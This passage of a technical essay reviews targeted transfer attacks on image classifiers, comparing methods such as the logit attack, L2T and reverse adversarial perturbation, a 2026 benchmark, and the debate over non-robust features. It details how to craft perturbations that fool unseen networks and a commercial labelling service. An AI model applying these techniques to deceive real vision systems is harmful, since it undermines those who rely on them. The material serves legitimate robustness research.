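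Inception-v3 remained a difficult target, and some models remained poor sources. The logit attack succeeded on 11.2% of images when transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, and on 62.7% when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Wu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a network is a better source if it has skip connections, the shortcuts in ResNet and DenseNet that carry a layer's input past the layer. In terms of the made-up example with shared and private gradients, VGG-16's gradient would have the larger private part.

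### Unlikely targets, a commercial service and perturbations without a photograph

Targeted examples transfer more often when the target class already ranks highly for the unaltered photograph. Zhao and colleagues ranked all the classes by their scores on that photograph and chose targets from different places in the ranking. With the logit loss, the success rate fell from 83.8% for the runner-up class to 52.8% for the class in last place. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. The decline is consistent with both explanations, since a highly ranked class may lie just across a boundary or may already share patterns with the photograph. But the logit loss still succeeded more than half the time with the least likely of 1,000 classes, so transfer doesn't depend on the photograph starting close to the target class.

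They also sent 100 images, computed on four different networks together, to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned the target class, or something close to it in meaning, for 18% of the images made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy. Both kinds removed the correct label equally often, in 51% of cases. The logit loss was therefore no better at destroying the evidence for the true class, only at adding evidence for the chosen one. (A hundred images is a small sample, and the researchers had to decide which labels counted as close.)

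In another test, Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and put no limit on the perturbation. The resulting images partly resembled the target class, and DenseNet-121 assigned that class to 84.1% of them and VGG-16 to 74.2%. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on robust features that networks share with people, whereas non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer. The test supports this for unlimited perturbations, but it is weak evidence about perturbations limited to 16 levels, which leave much less room for anything a person could recognise.

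Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit attack with TTP, a method that trains an image generator for each target class. TTP learns from a large collection of photographs, and its perturbations show the target class more clearly. With ResNet-50 as the only source and a budget of 16/255, TTP did slightly better on DenseNet-121, with 79.6% against 75.9%. With half that budget, the logit attack did better, with 44.5% against 37.5%. With four ResNets as sources and the smaller budget, the logit attack reached 92.6% and TTP 63.2%. Zhao and colleagues expected TTP to fall behind at the smaller budget, reasoning that it relies on visible patterns that need a larger one. If so, the logit attack must use something that needs less. These tests covered ten target classes, so the rates may not hold for all 1,000.

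Finally, they computed universal perturbations. For each target class, they ran the attack on a plain grey image and then added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 photographs. VGG-16 classified the photographs as the target class 65.9% of the time with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. The rates were 22.8% and 9.2% on ResNet-50, and 4.7% and 2.6% on Inception-v3. The researchers appear to have tested each perturbation on the network they computed it on, so the experiment measures transfer between photographs, not between networks. Even so, a perturbation computed without the pug photograph can make a network classify the pug as a sea lion, as the feature explanation predicts.

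### Changing the image, or mixing in other images

Random resizing belongs to a large family of methods called input transformation. Gu and colleagues give a general formula for untargeted attacks. The targeted version is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_T\Big[L\big(f_s(T(x+\delta)),\, t\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is a random change to the image, such as resizing, rotating or warping it. In each round the attacker computes the gradient on one or more changed copies, so the perturbation has to work on all of them on average.

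L2T, the method of *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), also adjusts which transformations it uses during the attack. It gives each transformation a probability. In each round, it draws several random sequences of transformations, applies them to copies of the image, uses those copies to update the adversarial example, and then updates the probabilities. *Everywhere Attack* divides the image into small regions and attacks them together, so that evidence for the target class is present wherever a network's attention falls.

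The feature explanation accounts for this easily, and the boundary explanation can account for it too. A photograph of a sea lion still shows a sea lion when it is smaller or off-centre, and networks learn patterns that tolerate such changes. A quirk of one network that depends on exact pixel positions will often disappear when the image changes size, so averaging over sizes favours patterns of the class. On the boundary explanation, resizing the input before classifying it in effect gives the network slightly different boundaries. Averaging over many resizings then amounts to attacking an ensemble made from one network, and should place the image where small differences between boundaries do not change how it is classified.

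Feature mixing alters the network's internal activations. In Clean Feature Mixup, the attacker runs the altered pug image through the source model and, at certain layers, randomly mixes its activations with those of other, unaltered photographs. The perturbation then has to produce a high sea lion logit even though the activations also contain evidence for, say, a teapot. According to the feature explanation, this requires stronger and more general evidence for the target class, while according to the boundary explanation, it requires a position deep enough inside the sea lion region to withstand the disturbance. The success of either technique therefore can't show which explanation is right without an independent measure of the image's depth in that region or the perturbation's feature content.

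### The benchmark of 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The rows below use ResNet-50 as the source model, a budget of 16/255 and 300 attack rounds. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other, so their design is very different from ResNet-50's.

| Method | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
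|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 46.0% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 54.7% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

With a single source model, the best of these attacks makes an ordinary black-box model output the target class roughly 40% to 80% of the time. Inception-v3, which Zhao and colleagues could hardly attack, is now about as vulnerable as VGG-16. Even ViT, the most resistant of the ordinary networks, outputs the target class about 400 times as often as a random choice among 1,000 classes would.

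L2T and SU, a method that attacks the whole image and a random crop of it together, both reach 100% on ResNet-50, but on VGG-16 L2T reaches 80.5% and SU only 6.2%. The two networks and their boundaries are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the perturbations. If generally close boundaries were enough for transfer, SU's images would have transferred too. Boundaries could still explain the difference if L2T takes the images deeper into the target region, but the benchmark did not measure depth. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of transfer to differences in both decision boundaries and features.

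The plain ensemble attack of 2016 does badly in this benchmark. Its sources were apparently ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, the four that Wang and colleagues used in their untargeted ensemble test. Its success rate was at least 98.9% on three of them but only 40.4% on VGG-16, as one might expect, because its loss averages probabilities and so can be low even when one network gives the target class a low probability. On the four transformers, its success rate was between 0% and 0.9%. An attack that uses one source model and well-chosen transformations now does far better than one that uses four source models without transformations.

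### How far to trust the figures

The logit row is a poor guide to Zhao and colleagues' method. The attack succeeded on only 57.2% of images on its own source model, where Zhao and colleagues had near-perfect success, so something went wrong before transfer was tested. The cause may be the newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend, which were trained with stronger data augmentation, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. The logit loss could also raise the sea lion logit while leaving another class on top, because the loss does not include the other classes. Either way, the gap between 22.8% here and 62.7% in the earlier paper shouldn't be taken as a failed replication.

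SU also ranks differently depending on who tests it. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced SU, reports an average gain of 6% over ODI, a method that renders the image onto three-dimensional objects. In the benchmark, however, ODI beats SU on VGG-16 by 21.3% to 6.2%. The original comparison may have combined SU with other techniques, which the benchmark does not do.

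The averages that Wang and colleagues report are too high as measures of transfer because they include the source models. The 2016 ensemble averages 26.2% over all thirteen models, but 0.3% over the nine that remain after excluding the four networks on which the attack was presumably computed. SU's average falls from 10.8% to 3.4% without ResNet-50.

The benchmark's text is also inconsistent with its tables in places. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere Attack the state of the art, although L2T equals or beats it on every model. They may have meant the best method designed specifically for targeted attacks, which would exclude L2T. But they also write that such methods generally outperform untargeted ones adapted to the task, although the averages for input transformations mostly show the opposite. Their printed formula for the success rate counts any misclassification, which is the untargeted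 measure. They can't have used it for most of the targeted results, because even weak untargeted attacks score around 40% on the adversarially trained model, where the targeted rates are close to zero.

OPS, an input-transformation method, scores 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT, but 45.2% on the adversarially trained model and 39.1% on DiffPure. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes how OPS averages gradients in each round over many combinations of a random transformation and a small random perturbation. Nothing in this procedure explains why an attack would succeed more often against defended models than against ordinary ones. The defended figures look like counts of any misclassification, not just those into the target class, so someone should rerun the row before anyone cites it as a breakthrough.

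The newer *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026) uses ResNet-50 to guide an image generator, and counts an attack as successful if the target class is among the black-box model's five most probable classes. All three versions of the method transferred best to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and worst to VGG-19. These rates don't update the table because they can't be compared with the benchmark's: the success criterion is looser and the images are generated.

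### Why the adversarially trained model resists

Of the 25 methods in the targeted tables, 24 score 0.3% or less on the adversarially trained model. Defences in general are not this effective. Against HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, L2T still produces the target class in 86.8% of cases.

Both explanations can be consistent with the failure, since adversarial training may change a model's boundaries as well as the features it uses. The result is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' claim that targeted transfer relies on robust features. If perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 contained many such features, an adversarially trained model should be especially likely to respond to them. Perhaps the sea lion logit does rise a little but stays below the "pug" logit, which the benchmark would still count as a failure. But the success rate is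 80.5% on VGG-16 and only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model, which suggests that most of what transfers between ordinary networks is non-robust.

Very large ensembles may be different, since the 64-network perturbations of Chuan Liu's team did work better against adversarially trained networks.

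## Measuring how close two models' decision boundaries lie

A better attack may succeed only because it moves the image farther past the source model's boundary, far enough to cross the black-box model's boundary too. How plausible this is depends on the distance between the two boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues measured that distance, and their results make the strongest case for the boundary explanation. However, they used untargeted attacks and two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels each) and DREBIN (malware detection, reduced to 1,000 features per program).

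### The gap along a line

Start from an image $x$, say a handwritten 3, and pick a second point $x'$. The direction from the first to the second is the unit vector

$$d = \frac{x'-x}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

In symbols, the distance $D$ to a model's boundary in that direction and the gap $G$ between two models' boundaries are

$$D_d(f,x)=\min\{\epsilon>0 : f(x+\epsilon d)\ne f(x)\}, \qquad G_d(f_1,f_2,x)=\big|D_d(f_1,x)-D_d(f_2,x)\big|$$

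Tramèr and colleagues used three kinds of $x'$: the nearest test image from another class, an adversarial example computed on the first model, and an image of random pixels that the first model put in another class. They moved along the line in steps of 0.05 until the prediction changed. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

For most pairs of models, the gap was smaller than the distance in all three directions. On the way from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. Between two neural networks in the adversarial direction, the average distance was 1.64 and the average gap 0.32. Going by these averages, a perturbation of length 1.96 would cross both boundaries, and the attack used length 5. (Spread evenly over a digit, length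 5 changes every pixel by about 46 levels out of 255, so these are heavy perturbations by ImageNet standards.)

A gap smaller than the distance is only weak evidence that the boundaries are close, though, because two accurate models must both change their prediction somewhere on the line between a 3 and a neighbouring 8. If each model placed its boundary at random on that line, the average distance would be half the length of the line and the average gap a third of it, so the gap would be two thirds of the distance even though the models had only accuracy in common. The measured boundaries were closer than accuracy alone would explain. The gap was less than a quarter of the distance for the logistic regression, and about a fifth for the two neural networks in the adversarial direction, where accuracy doesn't require the second network to change its prediction at all.

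The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source model. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because they trained a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the others, which gives the attacker a different problem to solve.

They also measured how far adversarial training moves a boundary. When the black-box model was adversarially trained, the average gap in the adversarial direction nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.63. The gap was still small next to a perturbation of length 5, so untargeted examples kept transferring. This was an early form of adversarial training on an easy dataset, so we can infer little from it about the ImageNet model in the 2026 benchmark, which almost never output the target class.

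A targeted version of the measurement would require finding where the target class starts and ends along the line in each model, not just where "3" ends. The far edge could matter as much as the near one because the held-out network's target-class region in the 2016 slice was small.

### How many directions two models share

A result along one line through an image could depend on a lucky choice of line, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many adversarial directions as possible, all at right angles to each other, and counted how many also worked on a second model.

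Their method treats the loss as a straight slope near the image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, a small perturbation $r$ raises the loss by about $r \cdot g$. The attacker wants perturbations of length $\epsilon$ that each raise it by at least $\gamma$, enough to cause an error. Each one must then have a cosine of at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\epsilon \|g\|)$ with the gradient. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its lemma needs it this way round.) For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras. With $k$ directions, $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, so the largest possible number is

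$$k = \Big\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \Big\rfloor = \Big\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2 \|g\|^2}{\gamma^2} \Big\rfloor$$

as long as this doesn't exceed the number of pixels. Since nobody knows in advance how much extra loss causes an error, the researchers tried several values of $\gamma$ and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations. These are the averages per MNIST digit, for perturbations of length 5:

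| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source model | Directions that also fool the black-box model | Random mixtures that fool the source model | Random mixtures that fool the black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The random mixtures are perturbations drawn from the space the directions span. Their success means the adversarial examples fill a connected region instead of lying on a few isolated lines. A region with many dimensions is more likely to overlap with another model's adversarial region.

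The figure of about 25 shared dimensions in the paper's summary comes from the fully connected pair. Convolutional networks, which are closer to the image classifiers that attackers care about, shared only about two. The count also depends on the perturbation's length. In the formula, $k$ grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so halving the length to 2.5 would reduce 44 directions to about 11. With 44 directions, each is at 81 degrees to the gradient, and a perturbation along it succeeds only because the perturbation is so long.

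Another method searches for perturbations only within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, and it can find smaller ones. It fooled the source model on 93% of the digits, but only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the usual single step along the gradient. The boundary explanation predicts this low transfer rate for images that barely cross the source model's boundary. The feature explanation can also account for it if the smallest perturbations are mostly adversarial bugs.

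### Proofs for simple classifiers

Some of this can be proved for simple models. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) begin with linear classifiers for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Such a classifier outputs the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle + b$. Charles et al. call a direction adversarial if a step of some length along it changes a correct prediction.

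Not every adversarial direction transfers, even here. But suppose that several linear classifiers all classify the same training set perfectly. One of them leaves the widest possible margin between the two classes, and its weight vector $w^*$ is a weighted sum of training images:

$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

Now take any of the other classifiers, with weights $w$ and margin $\gamma_h$, which is the lowest value of $y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b)$ over the training set. Because the $\alpha_i y_i$ add up to zero, we can add $b$ to every term without changing the sum:

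$$\langle w, w^*\rangle = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \big(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b\big) \ge \gamma_h \sum_i \alpha_i > 0$$

So a step against $w^*$ lowers the score of each of these classifiers, and a long enough step takes any positive image across all of their boundaries. A long enough step along $w^*$ takes any negative image across them. The required length can be very large. The paper remarks that a single length suffices for every training image and every classifier, but its corollary guarantees this for only one image per classifier.

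The more realistic theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ images from the same source. It assumes that the images and weights have bounded lengths, at most $R$ and $B$, that the two training runs are independent, and that each classifier is right and confident on all but a fraction $\rho$ of its own sample. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - 4/n^2$, one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

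$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

images from each sample. With 60,000 images, $\rho = 0.05$ and an invented value of 10 for $BR$, that is about 45,900 images, or 76% of each sample.

For neural networks, Charles and colleagues need stronger restrictions. The network may have only two layers, with units that output zero for any negative input, and the final layer's weights can't be negative. A single direction is then adversarial at every image labelled −1, for all such networks that classify a training set correctly. This is because the restrictions make the network's score a convex function, so its slope along a line never decreases, and far out the slope is the same on all parallel lines. The score rises from a negative training image to a positive one, so moving in that direction from any starting point must eventually raise the score above zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee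 this kind of shared direction for images labelled +1.

None of these theorems covers targeted transfer. With more than two classes, Charles and colleagues can guarantee a direction that moves an image out of its class for every accurate linear classifier. They point out that the image might not end up in the target class, because the step can raise another class's score more than the target's.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), drop the restriction to simple networks and instead assume a particular form for what a classifier has learned. Their starting point is that natural images occupy a thin curved surface in the space of all images. A classifier's score is then the product of two factors:

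$$f(x) = f_b(x)\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{r - \mathrm{dist}(x, M)}{r + \mathrm{dist}(x, M)}$$

The first factor, the semantic classifier $f_b$, is positive or negative depending on which class's images are closer to the input. The second factor, $\phi$, depends only on the input's distance from the surface $M$. It is 1 on the surface, 0 at distance $r$ and negative beyond that. If $r$ is 2 and a perturbation moves an image to a distance of 3 from the surface, then $\phi = -0.2$ and the score changes sign, although $f_b$ still has the right sign.

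This is meant to explain why adversarial examples from inaccurate source models also transfer, which Chen and Liu regard as contradicting the boundary explanation. They prove that if the source and target models have the same $\phi$, the source's adversarial examples fool the target even when the source's $f_b$ is often wrong, provided that the original image lies in the part of the surface that the source has learned. But two models with the same $\phi$ change their predictions at the same distance from the data, so the theorem assumes a shared boundary and attributes it to both models having learned the shape of the data. An inaccurate source model also does not contradict a local version of the boundary explanation, since two models can disagree about many images and still have close boundaries around the original image.

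Their proofs cover only two classes, so any misclassified input is assigned to the other class. Their definition for more classes multiplies all the scores by the same $\phi$. If $\phi$ were negative, it would reverse the ranking, and the model would predict the class with the lowest score, regardless of the attacker's target. As it stands, the mechanism can't explain why two networks would both classify an adversarial image of a pug as a sea lion.

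### Flat regions of the loss

Another version of the boundary explanation does deal with the target class. Suppose that the source model's loss for "sea lion" stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, at every point within distance $r$ of the adversarial image $x'$. Since the loss is $-\log p_t$, the source model gives "sea lion" a probability above one half at all of these points and therefore predicts it everywhere in that neighbourhood. Now suppose that the black-box model's boundaries are the source model's boundaries displaced by less than $r$. Its prediction at $x'$ is then the source model's prediction at some nearby point:

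$$f_b(x') = f_s(x'+u) \quad \text{with } \|u\| < r$$

That point is inside the neighbourhood, so the black-box model also outputs "sea lion". An image in a narrow pocket of the sea lion region may not transfer, even if its loss is just as low.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, built an attack on this idea. It minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood instead of the loss at one point:

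$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\; \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le r} \; L\big(f_s(x'+n),\, t\big)$$

In each round, the attacker first takes several small steps that make the image look *less* like a sea lion to the source model. The attacker then computes the gradient at the resulting image and uses it to update the adversarial image from before those steps. This works better if the attacker runs the ordinary attack for the first 100 of 400 rounds and adds the small steps only after that. With eight small steps in each later round, this version needs about seven times as many gradient computations as the ordinary attack.

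The table shows targeted success rates without and with the late-start version. The source model is ResNet-50, the budget is 16/255, and all the attacks use the logit loss.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 6.3% → 29.6% | 2.2% → 20.6% | 0.1% → 2.4% |
| Random resizing | 62.6% → 73.9% | 57.2% → 69.3% | 1.5% → 10.1% |
| Momentum, smoothing and resizing | 74.9% → 88.5% | 62.8% → 81.5% | 10.9% → 33.2% |
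| The same, plus mixing in other images | 91.4% → 93.6% | 79.9% → 86.3% | 50.8% → 64.1% |

The starting figures in the third row are close to those that Zhao and colleagues reported for their logit attack, so the baseline seems sound. The gains are largest where the ordinary attack does badly, but on a vision transformer the strongest combination rose only from 3.3% to 7.4%. Google Cloud Vision's ten labels included the target class, or something the researchers judged equivalent, for 342 of 500 images, up from 232.

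The flat-region argument can't fully explain the attack's good results. Qin and colleagues set the radius $r$ to 16/255, the same as the perturbation budget, so the neighbourhood of the altered pug always includes the original photograph. The argument requires the loss for "sea lion" to be low throughout that neighbourhood, but it can't be low at the original photograph, which the source model classifies as "pug". Yet the attack generally did better with larger radii, and 12/255 or 16/255 worked well in most cases.

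The inner search may also help because it repeatedly tries to remove the evidence for "sea lion", so the attack has to add evidence that survives. This resembles the definition of a robust feature, which has to remain predictive after the worst allowed perturbation. The attack's success therefore supports the feature explanation at least as strongly as it supports the boundary explanation.

### Does flatness predict transfer?

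An attack designed to find flat regions may succeed for reasons other than flatness. Qin and colleagues found that the loss around their images was flatter than with ordinary attacks, but they plotted it only for untargeted examples. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) claims the first empirical verification that examples in flat regions transfer better, and introduces PGN, an attack that penalises steep gradients around the image. In an untargeted comparison in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), 50.7% of PGN's images fooled a vision transformer, compared with 23.7% of the reverse-perturbation attack's. On MobileNet, the reverse-perturbation attack did slightly better, with 89.1% against 85.9%. Both attacks look for flat regions, so searching for flatness doesn't by itself determine how well the images transfer.

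Some of the same researchers later replaced the intuition with a theorem. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove an upper limit on the expected loss on black-box models. Leaving out constants and a term that shrinks as the number of source models grows, it has the form

$$\text{black-box loss} \;\le\; \text{source loss} + \text{sharpness} + \text{model discrepancy}$$

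Sharpness is the difference between the worst loss in the neighbourhood and the loss at the image itself. Model discrepancy measures how differently the two groups of models respond to images that already fool the source models. It replaces the assumption that the boundaries are displaced by less than $r$, and an attacker can't compute it without access to the black-box models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that flatness alone doesn't guarantee transfer, and they also recommend using source models with different weaknesses. They report that both measures contributed in their experiments, which included targeted attacks. But an upper limit on the loss doesn't imply that the flatter of two images will transfer better.

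A direct test would compute many targeted examples with one attack, measure how flat the loss is around each, and check whether the flatter ones transfer more often. No such test seems to have been published. The closest is in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which measures both flatness and average success rates. Adding its method to an existing attack made the loss flatter and raised the success rate. However, flatness values can't be compared between attacks, because some attacks produce larger losses overall and so appear less flat. This measure therefore can't be used to predict which of two attacks will transfer better.

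### Why the boundaries are close at all

The main objection to the boundary explanation is that it doesn't explain why the two models' boundaries are close. The obvious candidate is what both models learned from the data.

An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports this. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model learned this product, but a linear model can't use a product, so it kept relying on the strokes. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other, and an attacker had to combine the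 two kinds to fool both.

The boundary explanation is right about this case, in that the boundaries moved apart and transfer stopped. But the boundaries moved because the researchers added a feature that only one of the models could use.

They also produced transfer without attacking any model. They shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 by a length of 4 towards the other digit's average image. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a neural network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. In some of the shifted images, the other digit was faintly visible. With only two classes, every misclassified image is assigned to the class it was shifted towards, so this is a simple form of targeted transfer. The perturbation consists entirely of class information. The shared direction that Charles and colleagues found for linear classifiers is similar, since $w^*$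 is a weighted sum of training images from one class minus a weighted sum from the other.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) takes the similar boundaries of networks trained from different random starts as a sign that the networks use the same predictive features. It then uses transfer between such networks to measure how far a perturbation changes those features. Inferring shared features from similar boundaries is reasonable, but the measure relies on that inference and so can't serve as independent evidence for it.

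A defender of the boundary explanation can reply that close boundaries can still cause transfer even if shared features cause the boundaries to be close. The width of the gap between the boundaries also indicates how far past the source model's boundary an image has to go to transfer, which the feature explanation alone doesn't. Boundaries were also close on the way to images of random pixels, which contain no class patterns for the models to share. The models' common tendency to respond smoothly to their input might explain that closeness, which shared features don't obviously explain.

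This reply works better for untargeted transfer, because smoothness gives no reason for two networks to agree on "sea lion".

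## Training a new model on mislabelled adversarial images

If two networks' boundaries are close because both learned the same features, a third network should be able to learn those features from adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target classes. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

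### How the training set is made

1. The researchers train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the correctly labelled photographs. This is the source model.
2. They take a training photograph, say of a frog, and pick a target class. For the random-label set they draw it from all the classes, including the true one, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its right label. For the shifted-label set they take the next class on the list, so every frog becomes a horse and every dog becomes a frog.
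3. They run 100 rounds of a targeted attack on the source model, so that it classifies the frog as a horse. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation may have a length of at most 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, this changes each value by about 2 levels out of 255.
4. They label the altered frog "horse", train a new network from scratch on such images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs.

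| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set with shifted labels, all 5,000 frogs were labelled "horse", and the only pictures labelled "frog" showed dogs. The network trained on this set still classified real photographs far more accurately than guessing, which would give about 10% on CIFAR-10.

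Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test photographs for years, so their methods may have come to fit those particular pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection. The networks scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training on shifted ones. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 merged classes. Unless the researchers balanced the test set, more than half of it shows dogs, and a network biased towards answering "dog" will score well.

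### What shifting the labels controls for

Random labels leave a loophole, which the flippers and the speckle from the definition of robust features can illustrate. Suppose there are only two classes, and shifting the labels swaps them. If the attack pushes both features as far as it can towards the assigned label, the earlier figures give these correlations with that label (the correlation before the attack plus the push):

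| Feature | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flippers (robust) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 |
| Speckle (non-robust) | 0 + 2 = 2 | −0.3 + 2 = 1.7 |

With random labels, the visible flippers are initially unrelated to the label, so even a slight change by the attack can make them weakly predictive of the correct class. A new network could then classify real sea lions partly by their flippers. With swapped labels, the same change is far too weak to undo the wrong association. Whatever the network learns about flippers will then reduce its accuracy on real photographs, and only features that the attack can reverse will help.

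Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network trained on shifted labels applied the same shift to test photographs, for example by calling a real frog a horse. It did so on 16.2% of them. If its errors had been spread evenly over the wrong classes, the figure would have been about 6%, so the network did learn something from the visible content, but it gave the true label far more often.

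As a control, the perturbations were computed on an adversarially trained network instead. Perturbations of this size hardly change such a network's predictions, so they contain little that strongly indicates the target class. A new network trained on these images with shifted labels gave the true label for 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. So a network does learn to associate the visible content with the wrong label when the perturbation contains no stronger evidence for that label.

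The shifted-label result also addresses one of the strange cases that the formal definition allows, in which a useful robust feature is mixed with a useless fragile one. An attack could reverse only the fragile part, and the new network would then associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on real photographs.

### Goh's objection: robust features leak in

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from robust features in the random-label set. Goh trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten features, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of colour values, which is simple enough that its robustness can be proved. He then trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled images, using only these ten features as input. After training on random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. After training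 on shifted labels, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

Goh concludes that robust features explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The 88% seems to be a mistake, since it matches the Restricted ImageNet result and he tested on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy with random labels was 63.3%. Leakage of robust features would then account for more than a third of that accuracy. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because a nonlinear classifier might extract more. But the figure may also be too high, because he required the features to withstand perturbations of length 0.25 and the attack used 0.5, so some of them might not be robust against the attack itself. The control with an adversarially trained source model gives a similar figure, 25.2% with random labels.

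Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the concern in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and said it was one of the main reasons they made the shifted-label set. Goh had already granted that this set gives stronger evidence, and found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy of a model trained on it. The 43.7% is therefore the figure to rely on, and citing the 63.3% as the effect of non-robust features overstates that effect.

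### Wallace's objection: the new network copies the old one

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations aren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to relabel all 50,000 training photographs and discarded those it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

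In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits and then had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing and these labels, classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. The figure rose to 94.5% when he matched the clothing pictures to the digits in average brightness and contrast.

He explains both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The labels match the source model's predictions, so they contain information about how it classifies images even though they are wrong. Since the source model is accurate, a rough copy of it will be fairly accurate too.

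This would fit the boundary explanation. The source model's label for an altered image shows which side of the model's boundaries the image is on, and a new network might reconstruct the boundaries from many such images. Wallace's smallest experiment seems to show this kind of reconstruction. He scattered 32 points in a square, gave them random labels, trained a network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial versions of the points. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would get 16 on average. Because the labels were random, the data had no pattern to learn, and the second network could learn only the first network's boundary.

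Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can copy the source model's features, which is their own hypothesis, but can't be copying its weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. If a half-trained network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label also learns the association, which helps it recognise real frogs. If the source model had relied on patterns that don't hold for new photographs, the new network would have learned those patterns and done badly.

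They also doubt that consistent labels are enough to reconstruct a deep network's boundaries. The best evidence is in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran made adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful, even though their labels agree with the source model just as well.

The reply is right on the main point. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, unlike the one with 32 points, the researchers test on photographs that neither network has seen. A copied boundary helps classify those photographs only if it follows a pattern that real photographs share. The feature explanation describes the information that distillation passes from one network to the other.

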